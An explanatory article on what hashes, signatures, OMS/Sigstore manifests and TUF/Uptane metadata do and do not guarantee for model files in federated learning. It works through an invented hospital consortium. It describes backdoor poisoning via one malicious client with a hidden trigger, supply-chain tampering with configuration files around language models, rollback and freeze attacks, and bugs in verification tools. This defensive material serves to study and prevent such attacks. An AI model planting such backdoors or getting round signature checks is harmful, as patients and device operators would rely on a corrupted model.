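# Signed model files in federated systems: what hashes, signatures and ledgers guarantee against poisoning and unauthorised updates

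## What travels through a federated system, and who could tamper with it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many parties that keep their own data. A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights. Each party adjusts these numbers using its own data and sends the adjustments to a central server, which combines them. The finished weights are then sent as files to the machines that will run the model. Someone could change the numbers at any of these steps, and the altered model can give wrong answers without any error message. Two standard cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, let a machine check that the file it received is the one somebody approved. How much protection this gives depends on where the change happened.

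### Joint training and fleets of devices

The term "federated learning" comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues wanted to train models on what people type and photograph on their phones without copying any of it to a data centre (*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, 2016). A phone (the client) receives the current model, trains it on local data and returns only the resulting change, the client update. The server combines the client updates and never sees the data. It still has a great deal of power over the result, and McMahan and colleagues conceded that participants have to trust the server to some degree.

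The method now runs at scale on phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, and counts more than thirty language models that Google has trained this way and launched in its phone keyboard. It also suits a handful of institutions with large computers and data they are not allowed to share, which is why hospitals took it up. In 2020 twenty institutions on five continents, most of them hospitals, trained a model called EXAM that uses a Covid patient's chest X-ray and record to predict how much oxygen the patient will need. They had 16,148 cases between them and exchanged only weights. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the joint model scored on average 16% better than the models the sites trained alone.

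Such deployments are rarer than the number of papers suggests. Ding, Knoll and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation*, report that 5.2% of published studies of federated learning in healthcare are real-world implementations; most of the rest are simulations. Small hospitals still have the strongest incentive to join. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, used records from 21 Brazilian hospitals and found the significant gains concentrated in those with fewer than 500 patients. A consortium of this kind therefore wants many small members, whose computers it does not run.

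"Federated" is also used more loosely for a fleet of devices that run copies of one model and install new versions from a central party. The devices may contribute nothing to training. Releases, which are finished model versions, travel only from the central party to the devices. Many systems do federated training and then distribute the result as a release. For example, once the EXAM team had a refined model in October 2020, they put it on NVIDIA's public catalogue for anyone to download.

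A release is easier to check on arrival than a client update. The release is identical for every device, so a device can compare its copy with the one correct file. Client updates have no such reference, because twenty hospitals send twenty different updates and nobody knows beforehand what any of them should contain.

### One round of training at twenty hospitals

An invented consortium of 20 hospitals trains a classifier to sort scans into "suspicious" and "clear". The consortium's office runs the server. Every few months the office freezes the shared model, numbers it and publishes it as a release. Scanners in the hospitals, and in some clinics that took no part in the training, download and install it. The current one is release 7.

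A round of training begins when the server sends the shared model G to all 20 hospitals. Hospital i trains its copy on its own scans, which turns G into a slightly different model Lᵢ, and sends back the difference Lᵢ − G. That difference is its client update. The server then computes the new shared model G′:

G′ = G + (1/n) Σ (Lᵢ − G), with n = 20

Suppose one weight in G is 0.50. Ten hospitals train it up to 0.54 and ten leave it unchanged. The differences add up to 0.40, and the server adds a twentieth of that, 0.02, to get a new weight of 0.52. It does the same for every other weight, and there may be millions. The next round starts from G′. The formula does not limit how large a difference one hospital can send.

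This is a simplified form of the rule in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), where the server picks a random subset of clients each round and multiplies the sum by an adjustable learning rate. When every client takes part and the learning rate is 1, G′ is the average of the 20 trained copies. McMahan and colleagues used a weighted average, in which a hospital with 10,000 scans would count ten times as much as one with 1,000. However, the server cannot count the scans itself because it never sees them. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks, gives every client equal weight so that a malicious one gains nothing by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

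All the hospitals should start a round from the same G. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition models on separate data and averaged their weights. The averaged model did better on the full training set than either original when both had started from the same random weights, but it did badly when they had started from different ones. So even without an attacker, the consortium has a reason to make sure that each hospital received the right file.

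Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that clients keep training a federated model throughout its deployment, so a malicious client that missed the chance to influence release 7 can try again for release 8.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short value of fixed length, the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. If anyone changes the last digit of a single weight in release 7, the hash is completely different. One definition of *hash function* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, likens the hash to a fingerprint of the file.

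There are far more possible files than possible hashes, so some files must share a hash. Security depends on nobody being able to find them. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash. Without it, an engineer could prepare a harmless model and a harmful one that share a hash, get the harmless one approved and install the other. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash as a given file. Without it, an outsider could take the published release 7 and construct a malicious file with the same hash. The engineer's attack is easier because it allows a free choice of both files. With an ideal 256-bit hash, blind search would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find a collision and about 2²⁵⁶ to find a second preimage, both of which are far beyond what is feasible.

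A hash is only useful to someone who already has the correct one to compare it with. If the download site prints the hash of release 7 next to the file, an attacker who controls the site can replace both. Digital signatures deal with this problem by using two matching keys. The consortium generates both, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. It computes a signature from the private key and the message, which in practice is a list of the release's files and their hashes. A scanner uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid for that message. It then hashes its own files and compares the results with the list.

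This works because signatures are unforgeable. *Security Considerations for ML-DSA* (Connolly, 2026), a draft on one of the newer signature schemes, describes the strong form of this property, in which even an adversary who can get the signer to sign chosen messages cannot produce a valid signature on any other message. An attacker might hold releases 1 to 7 with all their signatures, and might even have persuaded the office to sign a few test files, but still could not sign a fake "release 8". Copying the signature from release 7 would also fail, because the hashes differ. Unforgeability rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard, and that assumption is under strain for some older schemes. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) covers undisclosed flaws in cryptography now in use. In *What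 to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) thinks these flaws are likely to affect 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures.

According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature lets the recipient verify where data came from and that they are unchanged, and it stops the signer from later denying the signature. A hospital in a dispute over a faulty release could use the signature to show a court that the consortium had signed that very file. All of this depends on the scanner having the right public key. Connolly stresses that no signature scheme can establish whose key it is. That information has to come from somewhere else, such as the manufacturer, who might install the key at the factory. An attacker who can put their own public key on the scanner can sign any file and have the scanner accept it.

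### Eight places to interfere

The list below follows release 7 from the scans it learned from to the chip that runs it.

1. Training data. Someone relabels scans in a hospital's archive, or supplies bad ones from outside. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, cite a finding by Carlini and colleagues about public datasets that users fetch from a web address: when the domain name expires, whoever obtains it next can change the data at will.

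2. The client. An attacker who controls a hospital's training computer can do much more than supply bad data. They can change the training procedure, edit the weights by hand before sending them, and adjust their tactics from round to round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the difference on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. To make the model produce the attacker's chosen word half the time, 8 compromised clients were enough, against 400 when the attacker could only poison data.

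3. The network. Client updates go up and the shared model comes down, every round, and the route can be roundabout. Ding and colleagues trained a model between Utrecht and Heidelberg, where firewalls ruled out a direct connection. Heidelberg's client uploaded its weights to a cloud storage service, a stand-in client in Utrecht fetched them and passed them to the server, and the new shared model went back the same way. At five training passes a round and 1,000 passes in all, that makes about 200 round trips. Anyone able to write to that storage, or in control of the stand-in, would have had 200 chances to swap the weights.

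4. The server. Whoever runs it, or breaks into it, can ignore the averaging formula, leave hospitals out or add a client update of their own. Daly and colleagues list this among the main open problems of the field: current systems give outsiders little means of verifying what the server computed.

5. The build and signing step. An engineer turns the shared model into model files, meaning the weights together with the configuration and whatever else the software needs to run them. (For a language model that includes the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces, and the templates that lay out a conversation.) Somebody then approves the files and signs them. A change made just before that moment gets a signature along with everything else, and a thief who has the private key can sign files without going near the build.

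6. The download site. An intruder replaces the files for everyone who fetches them from then on, or intercepts them on the way to one particular hospital.

7. Device storage. Malware or a technician with a grudge edits the installed copy on a scanner's disk, possibly months after a clean installation.

8. Device memory. To run the model, the scanner loads the weights into working memory, and an attacker with enough access can alter them there while the file on disk stays perfect. Gan and Ghodsi's threat model covers tampering up to the moment the model enters the memory of the graphics processor, and stops there.

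Research on these eight points falls into two bodies of work that have little contact. Zakaria and Khalid (2025), in *A Review of Federated Learning Attacks*, sort attacks by whether they target the client or the server, and whether they happen during or after training. The only post-training attacks they include are attempts to extract private information from the finished model, so their scheme has no category for someone replacing the file. Gan and Ghodsi study files in transit, on hubs (public sites that host models) and on users' disks, and they assume that the signer is secure. Across both, the build and signing step gets the least scrutiny, although it is where the trained model becomes a file that scanners will treat as trusted.

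### Altered, unapproved, or poisoned

An altered file is a copy that differs from the one the consortium approved. If malware changes a few weights of release 7 on a scanner in hospital 4, the file's hash no longer matches the signed list and the next check will fail, even if the change is too subtle for any doctor to notice. Hashes and signatures work best against this kind of tampering, provided that the scanner runs the check and the checking software is sound.

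An unapproved release is a complete, working model that nobody with authority has cleared for this scanner. It might be an experimental version that a researcher installed to try out. If it has no signature, or one from an unknown key, the scanner can refuse it. Release 4 is no longer approved, because the consortium withdrew it after it began missing small tumours. But its signature is still valid, so an attacker who reinstalls it (a rollback attack) passes both checks.

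Poisoning means corrupting training data or client updates so that the resulting model misbehaves. Suppose someone at hospital 13 trains the local copy to call a scan "clear" whenever a small metal marker lies in one corner of the image. This is a backdoor, hidden misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The server correctly averages the 20 client updates, including the poisoned one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that the joint model can be just as accurate as before on its ordinary task, so it passes the consortium's tests and the office signs it. Every scanner then correctly verifies that release 7 is the approved file and installs it with the backdoor.

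Poisoning also affects more devices for the same effort. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. The attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards to fool a model without a backdoor, but a backdoor planted during training works in every car that runs the model. In the consortium, the person at hospital 13 needs access to only one training computer, while someone tampering with installed copies has to break into each scanner separately.

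Hashes and signatures detect tampering by checking a file against an approved version. Poisoning changes the version that gets approved, and there is no earlier correct copy of release 7 to compare it with, because each round is meant to change the weights. Gan and Ghodsi blur this distinction somewhat by counting an incident at ByteDance, where an intern sabotaged the company's internal models, among attacks that were possible because nobody verified authenticity. That is right if the intern altered models that somebody had already signed, but if the sabotage came before signing, the signature would have covered the sabotaged models.

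A dishonest server operator or an engineer at the build step can have the same effect by replacing the model shortly before the office signs it, without corrupting any data or client update. A scanner that checks only the hash and the signature cannot distinguish this case from the one at hospital 13.

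## How is a model signed, and what does a valid signature prove?

To check release 7, a scanner needs a list of the model's files with their hashes, a signature on that list, and a way to identify the signer. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation, puts all three in one small file that is distributed with the model. It works for models of any size and file type. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, presents the format.

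### One signature for many files

If the office signed each file of a release separately, an attacker could combine the weights of release 7 with a configuration file from release 4. Both files would have valid signatures, although nobody had tested them together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a reason against signing file by file. The office could instead pack all the files into one archive and sign that, as publishers of operating systems do. This prevents such combinations, but the office would have to hash the whole archive again after changing one line of configuration, and a device that needs only some of the files would have to download all of them to check any. Red Hat notes that the weight files of large models are often tens of gigabytes, compared with about 6 gigabytes for an operating system.

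OMS signs a manifest, which lists the model's files with a hash for each. The signature covers the whole list, so nobody can mix files from different releases, but a computer can still hash the files in parallel. Hubs often offer the same model in several file formats, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), points out that someone who downloads one format can check just those files. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, makes the tool that implements OMS. The tool can also split a very large file and hash the pieces, which are 1 GB by default according to its change log, Sigstore's *Releases*.

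Red Hat also argues that archive signing suits federated learning badly, because a small contribution from one client invalidates the signature. A manifest does not solve this, because every round of training changes the weights and their hash, so the manifest must be updated and signed again. The consortium avoids this extra work only because it signs finished releases rather than the shared model after every round.

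The signature file is detached: it sits next to the model files and leaves them unchanged. Putting the signature inside the weights file would change the file's hash, and each format would need its own rule for which bytes to skip when hashing. CoSAI rejects that approach because the number of model formats keeps growing. An attacker can delete a detached signature to avoid the check, so a scanner has to refuse any model that arrives without one.

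### From a folder to a signature file

Suppose release 7 consists of three files: `weights.safetensors` with the weights, `config.json` with the settings, and `preprocessing.json` with the rules for scaling an image before it goes into the model. The office's signing tool makes a signature file from them in four steps.

1. Hash the files. The tool computes a hash of each file, with SHA-256 or one of two alternatives, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3. It skips files that belong to the version-control system git.

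2. Build the manifest. The tool writes the paths and hashes in a canonical form, which means one fixed order and layout. Without it, two computers could list the same files in a different order and get different hashes for the list. CoSAI mentions a further use: the tool can compute a single root hash for the whole model, which other documents can then cite. The manifest takes the form of an in-toto statement, a standard layout for claims about software. Its "subject" identifies the files, its "predicate type" identifies the kind of claim, and its "predicate" holds any further details.

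3. Sign it. The tool puts the statement and the signature together in a DSSE envelope (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). The signature covers slightly more than the statement. According to the documentation of *package dsse*, a software library for this format, the signer signs the text "DSSEv1", the length of the message type, the type, the length of the message and the message itself, with spaces in between. For a message "hello" of type "text", that would be `DSSEv1 4 text 5 hello`. Because the type is part of the signed text, an attacker cannot present a signature on one kind of document as a signature on another. The lengths fix where the type ends and the message begins.

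4. Attach the verification material. The tool wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds what a verifier needs to check the signature: a public key, a chain of certificates, or a certificate with proof of an entry in a public log. The result is one file, by default `model.sig`.

Gan and Ghodsi adopted the same layers for their system Sentry, which signs datasets as well as models.

In-toto's *Statement layer specification* lets a statement list several hashes of the same file, made with different algorithms, and counts the file as a match if any one of them agrees. If the office listed a SHA-256 hash and one from an old, broken algorithm, an attacker would only need a file that matched the old hash, unless the scanner refuses to use that algorithm. The specification also matches files only by hash and makes names optional. This would not be strict enough for a model, because someone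 could swap the names of `config.json` and `preprocessing.json` and both hashes would still be on the list. The OMS tool detects the swap because it compares paths and hashes together.

### One changed byte

The scanner first takes the key or certificate from the bundle and checks that it belongs to the expected signer. Then it checks the signature on the envelope. If the signature is valid, the scanner reads the manifest, hashes the three files on its own disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. CoSAI recommends this order and treats the model as valid only if every file matches.

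Suppose `config.json` contains the threshold 0.50, so that the scanner calls a scan "suspicious" when the model gives it a score of at least 0.50. Malware changes the 5 to a 9. The weights are untouched, but the scanner now calls every scan with a score between 0.50 and 0.90 "clear". The next check gives this result, with invented and shortened hashes:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash computed on the scanner |
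|---|---|---|
| `weights.safetensors` | 3b9e…71c4 | 3b9e…71c4 |
| `config.json` | a07d…e25f | 58c1…0b96 |
| `preprocessing.json` | e4f2…9a38 | e4f2…9a38 |

One hash differs, so the scanner rejects the release. The attacker could write the new hash, 58c1…0b96, into the manifest, but then the office's signature would no longer be valid. The attacker could instead make a new manifest and sign it with their own key. All the hashes would match and the signature would be valid, so only the check of the signer's identity would stop the attack.

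A signature on the weights alone would have missed the changed threshold. Arif, Lou and Zheng tested this kind of gap in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). They altered the text files and scripts around the models, but not the models themselves, to add harmless stand-ins for an attack, such as a banner, to the answers. On their five main models, the stand-ins appeared in 91% to 100% of answers without any defence, and in 75% to 82% when a signature covered the weights but not the altered files. The drop is odd, since a signature should have no effect on files it doesn't cover. The paper attributes differences of this kind to how the software displayed and filtered the answers.

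Signing the whole bundle blocks the attack if the original publisher signs it and users insist on that publisher's signature. Arif and colleagues say that signing the bundle blocks the attack by construction, but the attacker in their scenario is a developer who uploads a modified copy of someone else's model and could sign that copy too.

### Files outside the manifest

In a demonstration, Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite language model and then deleted `config.json`. Verification failed with a "signature mismatch".

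An extra file is harder to deal with. If an attacker adds a second configuration file, `config_local.json`, that the scanner's software reads automatically, all three original files still match the manifest. By default, the OMS tool rejects a folder that contains an unlisted file. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore unlisted files, which is convenient when a folder also contains logs or notes, but with this option the tool would accept the attacker's file.

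The signer can also leave files out on purpose. Since version 1.1.0, the tool records which files it ignored when signing and ignores them again when verifying. In *Signature verification*, IBM instructs Granite users to exclude git's files this way. Excluding files is harmless as long as nothing in the excluded places affects the model. The scanner would be safest if its software loaded only files listed in the manifest, because then nothing else in the folder would matter.

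### Keys, certificates and logins

The simplest way to sign is with a long-lived key. The office generates a key pair once, and the manufacturer installs the public key on every scanner. This works without an internet connection and involves no other company. But a thief who copies the private key can sign releases until somebody notices, and the office must then replace the public key on every scanner. The OMS tool can also use keys stored in a hardware device that is built not to reveal them, which makes copying much harder.

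In the SolarWinds breach, attackers slipped malicious code into the company's build process, and SolarWinds then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI names the breach as an example of what a leaked signing key can lead to, but it better illustrates a compromised build process, because stronger protection of the key would not have helped.

With a certificate chain, the scanner does not need the office's key in advance. A certificate is a signed document that links a public key to a name. The scanner holds the certificate of one authority, called the root. The authority signs a certificate for the consortium, and the consortium may sign further ones for its departments. The scanner checks these signatures back to the root. The office can switch to a new key by getting a new certificate, without any change to the scanners. However, the scheme relies on the authority not to issue a certificate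 in the consortium's name to someone else. If the office signs its own certificate instead, the scanner must get that certificate from a trusted source, just as it would with a bare key.

"Keyless" signing uses each private key for only a few minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for machine-learning models. An engineer logs in through Google, Microsoft or GitHub, and the login provider issues a token that confirms the account. The signing tool creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the key to the account and soon expires. The tool signs the manifest, a public log records the signature and the certificate, and nobody needs the private key again. A scanner can still verify the signature years later, because the log entry shows that the signature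 was made while the certificate was valid.

Sigstore also accepts accounts that belong to automated build systems, so the certificate can identify the exact program that built release 7. This is better than an engineer's email address, because an engineer could sign any file from a laptop.

Keyless signing is attractive because the office has no long-lived secret to guard or replace. PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, dropped an older kind of signature and now records which identity signed a package instead of which key. Publishers had already uploaded more than 20,000 of these records when PyPI announced the change in November 2024. But an attacker who takes over the engineer's account can get a valid certificate, so the office has to protect the account as carefully as it would a key. Scanners also have to trust the login provider and Fulcio. The public log helps the office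 discover signatures it did not make, but only if somebody monitors it.

### Naming the expected signer

Anyone with a Google account can sign a model this way, so an attacker can easily produce a malicious file with a valid signature from an unknown account. A scanner that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept it. Whoever configures the scanner needs to specify the expected account and login provider in advance, because a different provider might let someone else register the same name.

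For this reason the OMS tool has no default setting for verification. According to its package page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), no default would be sensible, so the user has to supply either the signer's identity and the identity provider, or a public key. IBM publishes the email address that signs its Granite models so that users can enter it. Like a published hash, the expected identity should reach the scanner by a different route from the model, or an attacker could replace both.

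Checking the signer's identity limits the damage from a flaw in the login step of sigstore-python, the library underneath the OMS tool. According to *PYSEC-2026-1924* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, an attacker on the network could trick a user into signing with an identity that the attacker controls. OSV rates the impact as low. A scanner that expects the office's account would refuse the resulting signature, so the main damage would be a failed release.

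### Bugs in the checking software

Everything above assumes that the verification software works. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the OMS tool on 4 April 2025. The next version, 1.0.1, fixed a serious bug. When verification failed, the command-line program also printed that it had passed and exited with the success code. An installation script normally checks only that code, so it would have installed the release with the altered threshold even though the tool had detected the mismatch.

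Other Sigstore tools have had flaws in how they check the signer. sigstore-js, the JavaScript version, let developers require certain details in a certificate but silently dropped the requirement before checking. OSV's *CVE-2026-48815* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, because programs that relied on those details could accept signers their developers meant to exclude. The flaw affected every version before 4.1.1.

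Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing software packages, accepted a signature accompanied by a genuine log entry for something else. An attacker still needed a stolen key or account, but could then sign without leaving a record where the victim would look for one. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-22703*, the developers had fixed the same flaw before and accidentally reintroduced it while reorganising the code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 as the fixes.

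Long-lived keys without a certificate are also affected. An office may set an expiry date for such a key, but sigstore-go, the Go version of Sigstore, did not check whether a signature was made before that date. OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) rates this as a minor flaw, fixed in version 1.2.1.

None of these attacks involved breaking a hash or forging a signature. Developers who build verification into a scanner should therefore test that it rejects a file with a changed byte, a file signed by the wrong account and a file with no signature.

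### Three kinds of claim

So far the office has signed only a list of hashes, but it can sign other claims about a model in the same way. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim, which differ in how much the scanner can check for itself.

| Claim | Example for release 7 | What the scanner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model consists of files with these hashes | That its own files have these hashes |
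| Provenance | The model came out of this training process, with these inputs | Only who made the claim |
| Property | The model finds 94% of tumours in this test set | Only who made the claim |

CoSAI writes that consumers can believe the information in a signed claim if they trust the signer and the signature is valid. If the claim turns out to be false, they can withdraw their trust. A signature shows who is responsible for a claim and stops anyone from editing it later without being detected. The signature can still be valid when the claim is false, for example if the office signs a figure of 94% when the real figure is 80%.

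Provenance claims are especially hard to verify for a federated model. The office can record which program combined the client updates and which hospitals took part, but it never saw the scans. It could ask each hospital to sign a statement about its own data, but would have to trust that the statement was true. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) explores how publishers could use Sigstore to prove properties of their training data rather than merely assert them. CoSAI lists federated learning among the areas where signing still needs research.

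CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity for organisations that sign models. At level 1 the office signs release 7 as a sealed package, which establishes who signed it and that it has not changed. At level 2 the office links signatures. If the consortium started from a model that a university had trained, the signed record for release 7 would refer to the university's signed model, and an investigator could trace a fault back to it. At level 3 the record also contains structured information about training, tests and compliance, which software checks against rules. A scanner could then refuse any release without a signed test result from an independent laboratory. OMS currently provides level 1. Its format can accommodate more, and CoSAI expects later versions to support signed provenance.

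If one member's record is incomplete, the whole chain of records is incomplete. If the university signs at level 1, the consortium can confirm that it received the right model but learns nothing about how the university trained it.

### What a valid signature proves

If the scanner's check succeeds, the files are byte for byte the ones that somebody signed with this key or under this identity.

A valid signature shows that a person or program was able to use the key or the account, which might be the office, a thief or an engineer acting alone. This conclusion also depends on a sound hash function and signature scheme, working verification software and, if a certificate is used, honest certificate authorities. It applies only to the files on the manifest, and only to the period between signing and checking, which is why CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible. If the office signs the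 model at the end of training and again at publication, comparing the two manifests will reveal any change an insider made in between.

A valid signature does not prove that the model is safe. Google (2025) promises that users can trust a signed model as long as the training infrastructure was not compromised. In the consortium, this infrastructure includes the computers of 20 hospitals, so the backdoor from hospital 13 would break that condition. Red Hat lists poisoning among the attacks that signing helps prevent, but this is true only if someone swaps in a poisoned model after the original is signed.

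A valid signature also does not prove that the model is accurate. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and that producers have to test for these separately.

A valid signature also does not prove who made the model, because anyone can download release 7 and sign it under their own name. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that another company compressing a model to run on smaller devices could add a backdoor and sign the result just as validly as a copy without one.

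Finally, a valid signature does not show that a release is current or that anyone approved it for this scanner. The office may have signed an experimental version for one laboratory with the same key it uses for everything else. Release 4, which misses small tumours, also still has a valid signature, because its files have not changed since the day it came out.

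## How can a device refuse a signed release that is outdated or unapproved?

Suppose the consortium discovers that release 7 misses tumours near the edge of a scan, and fixes the flaw in release 8. Release 7 still has a valid signature, so an attacker can get a scanner to install it, which is called a rollback attack. The signature file may not contain a version number, which NVIDIA describes as optional metadata in the OMS format. If included, the number would identify the file as release 7, but would not show whether release 8 exists.

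In a freeze attack, the attacker can instead hide release 8 from a scanner that still runs release 7, so the fix never arrives. A mix-and-match attack combines files that the publisher never offered together. The manifest prevents this within one release, but a scanner also runs image-processing software from its manufacturer, and an attacker could pair release 8 with an old version that scales images differently.

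The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for programs that fetch and install new software, addresses all three attacks. Work on it began in 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF doesn't depend on what the files contain, so it would work for models as well as programs.

### Four signing roles

TUF adds a few small signed files, called metadata, to the files a device might install. Four roles sign the metadata, each with its own keys.

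The root role signs a list of the public keys that belong to each role, and the manufacturer installs a first copy of this list on every scanner. The targets role signs the names, sizes and hashes of the approved files, here those of release 8. It can also delegate part of this job, so the office could let the manufacturer sign only for the image-processing software, in a separate targets file. The snapshot role signs a list of the current version numbers of all targets files, to fix which versions belong together. The timestamp role signs the hash of the current snapshot file at short intervals, even when nothing has changed.

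Every metadata file has a version counter and an expiry date. The expiry date follows a principle in The Update Framework's *Security* that trust should expire if nobody renews it.

The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives reasons for keeping the timestamp and snapshot files separate rather than combining them. Scanners download the timestamp file constantly, so it should be tiny. A program signs it automatically, so its key has to be on a networked server, where it is easiest to steal. The framework therefore gives this key very little power. The office can keep its model-approval keys offline, for example on a hardware device in a safe.

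Each role also has a threshold, the number of different keys that must sign. The office could give targets keys to an engineer, a radiologist and a security officer, and require signatures from two of them. The engineer could no longer release an experimental model alone. A scanner counts multiple signatures from the same key as one.

### Release 8 arrives at a scanner

A scanner runs release 7 and has stored root version 3, timestamp version 410, snapshot version 21 and targets version 12. The office now publishes release 8 with targets version 13, snapshot version 22 and timestamp version 411. The scanner makes these checks:

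1. Root. The scanner notes the time and asks for root version 4. If that file exists, enough of the keys listed in version 3 and enough of those listed in version 4 must have signed it. The scanner then asks for version 5, and so on until there is no newer one. The last one must not have expired.

2. Timestamp. The right key must have signed the file, its counter must be higher than 410, and its expiry date must be in the future. If the counter is still 410, there is nothing new and the scanner stops.

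3. Snapshot. The hash must match the one in the timestamp file, and the signature and expiry date must be valid. No targets file may have a lower version number than before, and none may have disappeared from the list.

4. Targets. The version must be 13, as the snapshot file states. Two of the three key holders must have signed it, and it must not have expired.

5. Model files. The scanner downloads each file, but no more than the listed number of bytes, so that an attacker cannot fill its disk with endless data. It compares the hashes, and only then does the installation program get the files.

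If an attacker resends release 7 with its old metadata, the check fails at step 2 because the scanner has already seen a higher counter. If the attacker sends the old weights with the new metadata, the check fails at step 5. If the attacker pairs release 8 with outdated image-processing software, the check fails at step 4, where the version number of the manufacturer's targets file must match the one in the snapshot.

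A freeze attack takes longer to detect. The attacker keeps sending timestamp version 410, and the scanner cannot detect that 411 exists. But if the office's timestamps are valid for one day, version 410 will expire within a day, and the scanner can then alert the hospital. The scanner still does not have release 8, since signatures cannot stop an attacker from blocking a connection.

Under a literal reading of the specification, the device stops without an error if the timestamp counter is unchanged, before checking the expiry date. An attacker could therefore resend the same file forever without triggering the warning, so developers should also have the device check the date on its stored copy. Uptane, a variant of TUF for vehicles, avoids this problem because it accepts an equal counter and goes on to check the date.

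The device needs expiry dates as well as counters. The Update Framework describes an attacker who offers a file that is newer than the device's own but not the newest. If the office has issued release 9 and an attacker offers release 8 to a scanner that still has release 7, the counters would pass the scanner's check because they have all gone up. Only the expired timestamp would show that release 8 is out of date.

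TUF's counters also track versions of the metadata, not of the models. If version 13 of the targets metadata lists both release 7 and release 8, an installer that requests release 7 will get it. To withdraw release 7, the office must remove it from the list and sign the list again. *PEP 458*, the proposal to use TUF for Python's package index, PyPI, handles withdrawn packages the same way.

As with signatures, the checking software can have bugs. AVID (2026), a database of AI-related vulnerabilities, records a flaw in the Go version of TUF that allowed rollback attacks, which TUF is meant to stop. Version 0.3.0 fixed the flaw.

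### Different releases for different hospitals

TUF gives every scanner the same list of approved files. A shared list is awkward if a regulator has cleared release 8 for hospital 4 but not yet for hospital 9, or if a children's hospital needs its own model. Carmakers have a similar problem, because a vehicle contains many computers from different suppliers and two cars of the same type may need different software.

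Uptane solves this with two repositories. The Image repository holds all the approved files, and people sign its list of them with offline keys. The expected interval between changes to this list is two weeks or a month, according to Uptane's *best practices*. The Director repository is an automated service that selects which of these files each vehicle should install. It keeps a database of every vehicle and its computers, and receives signed reports of what they have installed. It then signs a new instruction that gives a computer's serial number and the file that computer should install.

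A computer that performs full verification installs a file only if both repositories have signed for it and agree on its name, size and hash. They should also agree on its hardware type and release counter. Unlike TUF's version counters, the release counter belongs to the file itself, and a computer refuses any file whose counter is lower than that of the file it already has.

In the consortium, the Director would tell scanners in hospital 4 to install release 8 and those in hospital 9 to stay on release 7. An attacker who took over the Director could only choose among releases that the office had put in the Image repository. The release counter would stop them from going back to an older release, and the hardware type would stop them from installing a model made for another kind of scanner. But they could send release 8 to hospital 9 before the regulator had cleared it. Approval for a particular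 site therefore depends on the online keys, which are easier to steal than the offline keys used to approve the model in general.

Uptane lets car computers that are too weak for all these checks perform partial verification, in which they check only the Director's list of files. An attacker with the Director's key could install anything on these computers. According to Uptane, they also have no truly secure way to stop trusting a stolen key, because they never process the root file. A hospital scanner has enough computing power for full verification, but a small wearable sensor might not.

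A hospital may also want a say in what its scanners install. Uptane has two arrangements for owners of large fleets, such as rental companies. In the first, the hospital would run the only Director for its scanners, while the office keeps the Image repository. The hospital would fully control the timing of updates, but an attacker who broke in there could combine approved files that do not work together. In the second, the scanners would require agreement between the hospital's Director, the office's Director and the Image repository. An attacker would then have to take over both Directors to choose a bad combination, but the scanners could not install anything until the hospital and the office agreed.

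The Uptane standard mentions medical devices as a possible use. It explicitly excludes malware inside a trusted package from its scope, so a model containing hospital 13's backdoor would pass both repositories.

### Stolen keys

TUF's designers assumed that thieves would steal some keys, so they separated the roles to limit the damage. The table covers a thief who can also intercept a scanner's downloads.

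| Stolen key | What the thief can do if one signature is enough | What a 2-of-3 threshold changes |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new releases until another metadata file expires | Little, because all three keys would be on one server |
| Snapshot | Nothing without the timestamp key | Little if the keys are on one server; if they are apart, one key signs nothing |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide releases and combine approved files that do not belong together | Little if the keys are on one server |
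| Targets | Approve a malicious model, but scanners reject it without new snapshot and timestamp signatures | One key approves nothing |
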